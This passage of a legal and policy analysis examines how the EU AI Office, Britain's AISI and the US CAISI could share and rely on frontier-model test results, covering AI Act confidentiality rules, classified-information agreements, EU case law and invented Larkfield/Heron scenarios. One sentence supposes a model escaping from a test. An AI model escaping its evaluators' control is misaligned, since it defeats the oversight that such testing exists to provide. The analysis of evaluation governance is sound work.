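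Neither side has announced an arrangement on model testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen was still calling for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations at the end of September, so the talks had probably not produced an arrangement by then. The only publicly known working connection between CAISI and the AI Office is the international network.

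The talks could also weaken the Office if the Commission traded enforcement for lower tariffs, for instance by postponing an evaluation of an American model. It has not visibly done so, since it questioned American developers in August and November. Trade worries may have slowed the Commission, but delays also have ordinary causes, and it took almost two years to fine the social network X under the Digital Services Act.

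### Britain's own disputes with Washington

Britain was close to the United States on security but still faced trade disputes with it. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed a technology agreement covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. They promised to develop the partnership between CAISI and AISI, including staff exchanges and work on measuring advanced models' capabilities. In December the press reported that Washington had suspended the agreement because it was dissatisfied with progress in wider trade talks. Its complaints included Britain's digital services tax and food standards.

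The reported suspension had no visible effect on testing. AISI tested Mythos Preview four months later, and in July 2026 it published a joint report with CAISI on the Chinese model Kimi K3. The institutes did not need the new agreement to work together because they already had their 2024 memorandum.

A more direct threat came in September 2026, when the White House asked that American authorities test new models before AISI did. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Seventeen days after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), which relays that report, says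 American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration.

The White House and the companies did not immediately comment on the reported reversal, but it fits the AI minister's October statement that AISI was testing the latest models. The Straits Times mentions no British concession on tax or online speech in return. If both reports are right, American officials restricted and then restored a close ally's access within weeks, for reasons with no known connection to the trade dispute, so even Britain cannot count on keeping its access.

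### The European case on access

European governments argue that they should not lose access to important technology whenever Washington changes its mind. The export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came three days before the June 2026 G7 summit in Evian. Macron welcomed the US recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). He also warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could switch it off at any moment. Later that month, Regnier said the EU considered itself a trusted partner, not a security risk.

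Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that the leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" outside the United States, which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models to strengthen their defences against cyber-attacks. Such a scheme might help a French bank find flaws in its software, but it would not necessarily let the AI Office test a version of a model without safeguards. Macron's call for the relevant agencies to cooperate on security came closer to what a testing body needs.

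The European argument for access is stronger for testing than for general use. The United States can reasonably restrict who uses a model that helps attackers, as European governments do with their own military technology. It is harder to justify making a regulator wait to test a model already on sale in its market, particularly if the regulator can test it through a controlled connection.

### The proposed G7 testing group

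The clearest American refusal came in autumn 2026. France, which held the G7 presidency, proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, sought commitments at two ministerial meetings in September and October. She told the French Senate that the United States was not ready to join a statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026).

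France published a summary of the October meeting that mentioned the idea of a group, but the seven countries did not adopt it as a joint statement. To Pontiki's *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στην G7* (2026) reports that Le Hénanff proposed reopening the talks in December.

American policy in this case blocked a new way of sharing information, so it affected more than the tone of the relationship. A White House official called the proposal vaguely defined and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy, but did not cite secrecy or the AI Act as the reason. The refusal also affected Britain, Canada and Japan, which are all G7 members, so it is better evidence of a general American reluctance to join international bodies than of an unwillingness to work with the EU. Even with American support, the group would only have shared information, and each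 government could still have insisted on its own assessment.

### The push for global rules

Virkkunen told a conference in Brussels in late September that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American opposition. The EU also backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections in November, which gave Brussels some hope. According to a Financial Times article that Uuk summarises, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen thought working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. The Commission was also pursuing such rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

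The new Congress will probably not be able to impose such rules on the president. *How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble* (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026) points out that the Democrats lack the 60 votes that most laws need in the Senate. Trump has also threatened to veto AI regulation, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers. ECFR's *Friendlier Congress, restless president* adds that he will keep extensive powers over tariffs and alliances. Congress might do more for the AI Office by asking officials why CAISI stopped publishing its assessments, since the answers could become public without a new law.

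Cooperation on testing also does not require a global agreement. The American and British institutes started with a short memorandum, and CAISI and the AI Office could sign a similar one if both governments wanted it. The EU is already looking for other partners. In September von der Leyen promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating and verifying advanced models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). AISI's agreements with companies would still limit what it could share about American models.

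### Access during the dispute

European access to American models improved while the dispute continued. In the first week of September 2026, the Trump administration urged other countries at a G20 meeting in North Carolina to avoid the EU's approach to AI regulation, as Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reports. Virkkunen replied that the two sides often ended up addressing the same safety concerns. About a week later, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5.

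By October ENISA had access to advanced models from Google as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The Commission's Joint Research Centre was comparing leading American, European and Chinese models. It ran the Chinese ones, which anyone can download, on its own secure computers. The Commission has asked the centre and ENISA to build a shared platform for testing AI, which could give the EU more of the technical capacity it lacked when Mythos Preview appeared.

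None of this gave the AI Office itself access to an unreleased model. But three American companies were willing to work with an EU body during one of the worst periods in transatlantic relations, so the political dispute did not make access impossible.

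## Whether the law lets either side rely on the other's assessment

The AI Act neither forbids nor requires the AI Office to rely on a British or American test of a frontier model. The Office can read a published AISI report and decide how much weight to give it. The law becomes an obstacle when a finding is confidential or secret, or when the Office wants to use it against a company.

Article 39 of the Act lets testing bodies in other countries certify high-risk AI systems, such as some facial recognition systems, if the EU has an agreement with the country concerned. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no such provision. Such agreements can work between the US and the EU even in sensitive areas. Under one that took effect in 2017, American and European medicines regulators rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, once each has examined how the other's inspectors work.

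### Exchanging confidential information

The Act's main rule on sharing confidential information with foreign governments is Article 78(5), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* reproduces. It lets the Commission and the member states exchange such information, where necessary, with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU). They must first conclude an arrangement with those authorities that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.

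Read literally, the phrase excludes both AISI and CAISI, because neither regulates anyone. The Act does not define it, so a broader reading is possible. The rule is meant to let officials cooperate without exposing trade secrets, and a public institute with strict secrecy rules can protect those as well as a regulator can. But the law compels companies to give the AI Office their secrets, and courts tend to read exceptions to a duty of confidentiality narrowly. A company could fairly object that accepting the AI Office's supervision did not mean agreeing to share its secrets with a research centre in London.

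The Commission could reduce the risk by making the arrangement with a parent department. The US Commerce Department is a regulator in the ordinary sense because it runs export controls, and an arrangement with it could name CAISI as the recipient. AISI's parent department is less clearly a regulator, because it mostly makes policy and leaves enforcement to separate bodies.

Article 78(5) matters most when the Office sends information abroad. The AI Act does not require a confidentiality arrangement before AISI can send the Office an unpublished report, and the Office would have to protect any report it received. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, everyone who applies the Act should protect trade secrets, national security interests and the integrity of classified information. But to discuss the report usefully, the Office would soon have to share information too. If the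 Office asked AISI whether it had tested the filter that a company describes in its Model Report, the question itself could reveal something confidential.

Article 78(4) preserves the Commission's existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. This might help in an emergency, such as a model escaping from a test and the Office needing to alert the UK government. It is a weak basis for routine exchanges, because using it that way would make the conditions in Article 78(5) pointless.

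The company can also consent to the exchange. Competition authorities in Brussels and Washington regularly ask merging companies to let them discuss confidential documents with each other, and many agree because it speeds up the decision. An AI company might do the same to avoid two sets of tests. But its consent would not cover state secrets, and it could refuse whenever it expected the exchange to harm its interests.

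The Commission has not announced any Article 78(5) arrangement with Britain or the United States for AI models. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) maps the EU's AI cooperation with twelve countries, including agreements between governments. But a general partnership would not be enough, because an agreement to cooperate on research or computing does not in itself guarantee confidentiality.

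### Exchanging classified information

Separate agreements govern the exchange of classified information, whether or not the sender or recipient is a regulator. The Official Journal's *Agreement between the European Union and the government of the United States* (2007) covers exchanges with the US, and the Council of the EU's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2021) covers exchanges with the UK. Both apply to the Commission, so the AI Office can use them in principle, but neither requires a government to share anything.

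| | EU–US agreement | EU–UK agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest foreign marking covered | CONFIDENTIAL | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE |
| Clearance or equivalent authorisation required from | CONFIDENTIAL | SECRET |
| Use for a new purpose | Prior written approval | Prior written consent |
| Passing material to ENISA | ENISA not listed; needs American approval | ENISA not listed; needs British consent and assurances of protection |
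| Request from a court | No specific rule | The EU must tell Britain and take its views into account |

Both agreements also apply the need-to-know rule. For the EU's exchanges with Washington, an official's home country carries out the background check. A Dutch biologist in the AI safety unit would therefore need a background check by the Dutch authorities before reading a secret American test. An outside contractor would need a clearance, secure premises and American consent. These requirements could exclude many of the experts the Office relies on for technical help.

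The delivery route could also discourage American officials from sharing material. Written material normally goes to the registry of the Council, where the member states' governments meet, and the registry forwards it to those governments and the Commission. The United States can restrict a document to particular officials, but under the agreement this is meant to be exceptional. Before anything is sent, security authorities on both sides must agree that the recipient can protect it.

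These are practical burdens, and governments have dealt with them before. UK MOD's *Exchange of Classified Information with the EU* (2021) sets out procedures for British defence suppliers that exchange secret material with EU institutions. The 2007 agreement also lets the EU and the US conclude further agreements for particular purposes. A Council of the EU text on launching Galileo, the EU's navigation satellites, builds on that provision and the security rules attached to it. A similar agreement could cover frontier models, but no one has announced one.

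The EU–US agreement covers only formally classified material, so CAISI could use it to send the Commission a secret report but not one that is confidential but unclassified. British findings are easier to send because the EU–UK agreement also covers OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material, the label government departments use for information that is delicate but well short of secret. Such material doesn't require the clearance that applies to SECRET material. AISI could plausibly send test records this way if its contract with the company allowed it.

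### The national security reservations in the EU treaties

EU governments may also withhold some information from EU institutions. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

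American officials could give Germany's cybersecurity agency a secret briefing on a new model without involving the Commission, because the 2007 agreement leaves such bilateral arrangements intact. The AI Office could not force Germany to hand over the briefing, and originator control would probably stop Germany from sharing it voluntarily.

Neither treaty article gives similar rights to the American or British government or to a company, and neither puts frontier models beyond the Commission's reach. The AI Act excludes systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but if a model is also on general sale in Europe, its maker or a government cannot exempt it by calling it a security matter. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a member state cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking national security.

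### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice offers the most practical way for a foreign test to count in the EU. It requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. External testing is not required if the model is similarly safe to or safer than an earlier one, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

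Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as a person or organisation that is financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company and free from its control when reaching conclusions. The evaluator must have expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, maintain proper information security, and agree to protect any trade secrets it needs to see. The Code does not require the evaluator to be private, based in Europe or security-cleared.

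AISI and CAISI should therefore both qualify in the areas they know well. AISI is part of a government department and may not be a legal person, but the department can sign the agreement on its behalf. Both institutes depend loosely on the company because they need its permission to test. But every other evaluator needs that permission too, and the Code calls for companies to provide access and computing power, so this kind of dependence should not disqualify the institutes.

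The definition covers independence from the company but does not cover pressure from a government. Under it, CAISI would still be an independent evaluator even if White House officials softened one of its findings. The AI Office would have to account for such pressure when deciding how much weight to give the result.

A test by either institute could count towards a company's duty to obtain an outside evaluation, but only for the risks the test covered. After a cyber test by AISI, for instance, the company would still need outside evaluators for harmful manipulation. The test must also be rigorous. The Code considers 20 business days suitable, and an institute that has a model for three weeks gets only 15.

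In its Model Report, the company must attach any available reports from these evaluators, explain why it chose them, and describe the access and resources it gave them. It can instead have the evaluators send this description directly to the AI Office. AISI could therefore correspond with the Office about a test under the Code without an agreement between governments. One way to show that a result is reproducible is to securely give the Office the test data and code.

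A company could try to count a classified test as its required outside evaluation even if it cannot attach the report. The Code's wording seems to allow this, because it requires the evaluation but asks only for reports that are "available". But the company must also show that its evaluations were rigorous, and a fully redacted report would be poor evidence of that. The Office could request more information or test the model itself.

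Once a model is released, the Code also requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one are exempt. Companies must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. AISI or ENISA could apply under this rule to test a model on sale in Europe, though the company could choose other applicants.

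The Office can also endorse the international network as a source of information about risks. If it does, signatories must take relevant information from the network into account when they list a model's risks. A danger found by one institute could then become part of every signatory's assessment, although this falls short of accepting the institute's test result.

### The weight of an EU assessment in London and Washington

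Neither the British nor the American government has published a rule that gives weight to an EU assessment. Britain has no licensing procedure for frontier models in which an EU finding could replace a British one, and the American executive order of June 2026 does not provide for foreign assessments.

Britain has not promised to accept test results from its closer partners either. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 memorandum under which the two countries' institutes will share information and research findings. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* followed in November and provides for sharing good practice in testing.

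Britain's October 2026 agreement with Canada goes further. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* reproduces the two governments' plan to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". They will also explore coordinated evaluations and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The recognition concerns security practices, so Britain could still test a model that Canada had already examined. No EU country belongs to the Five Eyes, but the Commission could agree to similar work on standards without joining.

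The UK and US have also had few EU findings to recognise, since the AI Office has announced no evaluation and ENISA has published no results on Mythos 5. That they haven't relied on EU findings is therefore weak evidence of distrust.

### Evidence that a regulator can disclose

AISI can advise a minister using evidence that it will never publish, but the Commission cannot fine a company that way, because the company has a right to reply and its outside lawyers can usually see the file. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees access to one's file and an effective remedy before a court. The Office may therefore be unable to use a secret finding in its decision, even if it finds the evidence convincing.

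The Court of Justice ruled on secret evidence in two 2013 judgments. *Kadi II* concerned Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because a United Nations committee listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The Commission had sent him the committee's summary of its reasons but had no evidence for them. The Court held that the EU had to show that at least one reason was well founded, and that Kadi did not have to prove his innocence. No one produced any evidence, so the listing could not stand.

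Under *Kadi II*, the EU cannot withhold evidence from its own judges just by saying it is secret. If security does prevent disclosure to the person concerned, the judges can consider alternatives, such as a summary, and must decide how far the person's inability to respond weakens the evidence.

*ZZ* concerned a dual French and Algerian national whom Britain had refused to admit on security grounds. A British tribunal had relied largely on evidence he could not see. The Court accepted that some evidence may have to stay secret because disclosing it could reveal how the security services work. But it required the tribunal to limit the secrecy to what was strictly necessary and to ensure he learned at least the essence of the grounds against him.

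The two cases apply only in part, because neither involved a technical regulator or a corporate fine. *Kadi II* offers the clearest lesson, because the Commission had adopted another body's conclusion without being able to defend it. The AI Office would be in the same position if it fined a company because CAISI had judged its model dangerous and CAISI then refused to supply the evidence. The Court also expected the EU authority to consider asking the United Nations committee for help when Kadi disputed the claims against him. The AI Office could likewise ask CAISI or AISI for help, but could not compel either to answer.

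The flexibility in *Kadi II* and *ZZ* would probably help the Commission less in a case about a fine. In competition cases, which are a closer comparison, the Court excludes incriminating documents that the Commission has not shown to the company. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), it confirmed that the Commission must then prove its case with the remaining evidence. The Commission would also struggle to show that it needed secret evidence if it could have run its own test with material it could disclose. An urgent restriction on a dangerous model is a better candidate for the approach in *Kadi II*, because the restriction is meant to prevent harm and a new test would take weeks.

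The General Court, which hears such challenges first, has a procedure for security-sensitive evidence. Article 105 of its rules lets it base a judgment on material that one side has not seen, if the material is essential and the court goes no further than strictly necessary. The procedure covers the security of the EU and its member states and their international relations, so it could apply to an American secret. But the 2007 agreement does not list the EU's courts among the bodies it covers, so the Commission would need American approval before giving them the document. The British agreement does provide for such a request.

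Secrecy causes fewer legal problems when a finding favours the company. If the Office concluded from a secret test that a model posed little biological risk, it could focus on other risks and would have no fine to defend. The Office would still need to know enough about the test to trust the result.

### A classified American test of a model sold in Europe

Larkfield, the invented Californian company, plans to release Heron in the EU on 14 September 2027. In August, CAISI tests the model in a classified laboratory, using 40 questions that Energy Department scientists took from secret research on a dangerous virus. Heron answers 26 (65%) correctly. On Larkfield's own proxy test, which uses harmless questions, Heron scores below the level at which the company's framework requires stronger safeguards.

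Larkfield blacks out the American result in its Model Report under the Code's national security exception, so the Office sees only the other, reassuring result. The Office can ask about the blacked-out passage, but Larkfield's cleared staff could commit a crime by answering fully.

American officials could solve much of this by declassifying one sentence, such as "Heron performs well on restricted virology questions". To share the full report, CAISI would also need consent from the Energy Department, which supplied the questions, and officials would have to consider whether the answers needed an export licence.

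Suppose they agree and restrict the report to two biologists in the AI safety unit. The security authorities confirm that the Commission can protect the report, and the biologists' home countries grant them security clearance. The biologists can check whether CAISI switched off Heron's safeguards and whether 40 questions were enough. They cannot show the report to their scientific panel without further consent.

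The American cover letter permits the Office to use the report to understand biological risks. Using it in a case against Larkfield would be a new purpose and would require Washington's written approval. If Washington agrees but insists that Larkfield's European lawyers not see the report, the Office faces the problem in *Aalborg Portland*. Even if Larkfield's cleared American staff know the result, its lawyers in Brussels would still be unable to challenge it.

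The Office's best option is to use the report to decide where to look. American approval should explicitly cover that use, since starting an enquiry may also go beyond "understanding". The Office can then open its own evaluation on the ground of systemic risk. It must not reveal the secret when it explains its reasons to the AI Board and Larkfield. It might be able to openly cite the discrepancy between Heron's general biology scores and Larkfield's reassuring conclusion.

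If each step takes as long as in the earlier Heron example, the Office has its own results after seven weeks. Unclassified questions may measure the danger less well than the American ones, but Larkfield can examine and dispute them. The American test would have helped the Office a great deal, but the Office could not have based a fine on it.

### A published British test of the same model

AISI also has access to Heron for three weeks in August. It removes the safeguards, gives the model ten attempts at a simulated company network and reports publicly that four attempts succeeded. The Office can read the report the day it is published, without a confidentiality arrangement or clearance.

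Larkfield attaches AISI's evaluation to the Model Report as an outside evaluation of cyber risk and explains why 15 business days were enough. If the Office finds the method convincing, it can accept AISI's finding that Heron is capable of such attacks and test only whether Larkfield's safeguards prevent them. The Office could grant this partial recognition under the present law.

Using the report against Larkfield would be harder. A success rate from ten attempts is imprecise, and Larkfield's experts would want to know whether faults in the simulated network affected any of the runs. Answering that question would require the transcripts, which AISI has promised to keep confidential.

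Larkfield can release AISI from that promise, and refusing might look suspicious. If Larkfield agrees, AISI could mark the transcripts OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and send them through the Commission's registry, with permission to use them in the case. If Larkfield refuses, the Office can demand any copies the company holds, but it has no power over AISI. The Office may find it easier to repeat the test, using the published report as a guide.

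### A European Model Report that Washington wants

The US government can ask Larkfield for Heron's Model Report, so it does not need to go through the AI Office. A European company is a harder case. Suppose Ardoise, an invented French company, releases a model whose report describes an unusual ability to find software flaws, and CAISI asks the Office for a copy so that it can warn American agencies.

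Because the report is confidential, the Office would have to show under Article 78(5) that the exchange was necessary, that CAISI counted as a regulatory authority and that an adequate confidentiality arrangement existed. No adequate arrangement exists, so the exchange would fail the test even if the other two conditions were met. The Commerce Department's export-control officials would more easily count as a regulatory authority, but the lack of an arrangement would also rule out an exchange with them.

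The 2007 agreement does not solve this, because an ordinary Model Report is confidential but not classified. The Office could classify a report if its disclosure would harm EU security, but should not do so merely to make sharing it possible. Even then, the lowest EU classification marking has no American equivalent.

If the Code requires Ardoise to publish a summary, CAISI could read it. CAISI could also ask the company for the full report, and Ardoise might agree if it wanted to sell to the American government. The Office could also send CAISI the report with the company's consent, but no American rule would require CAISI to accept the report's conclusions or test the model less.
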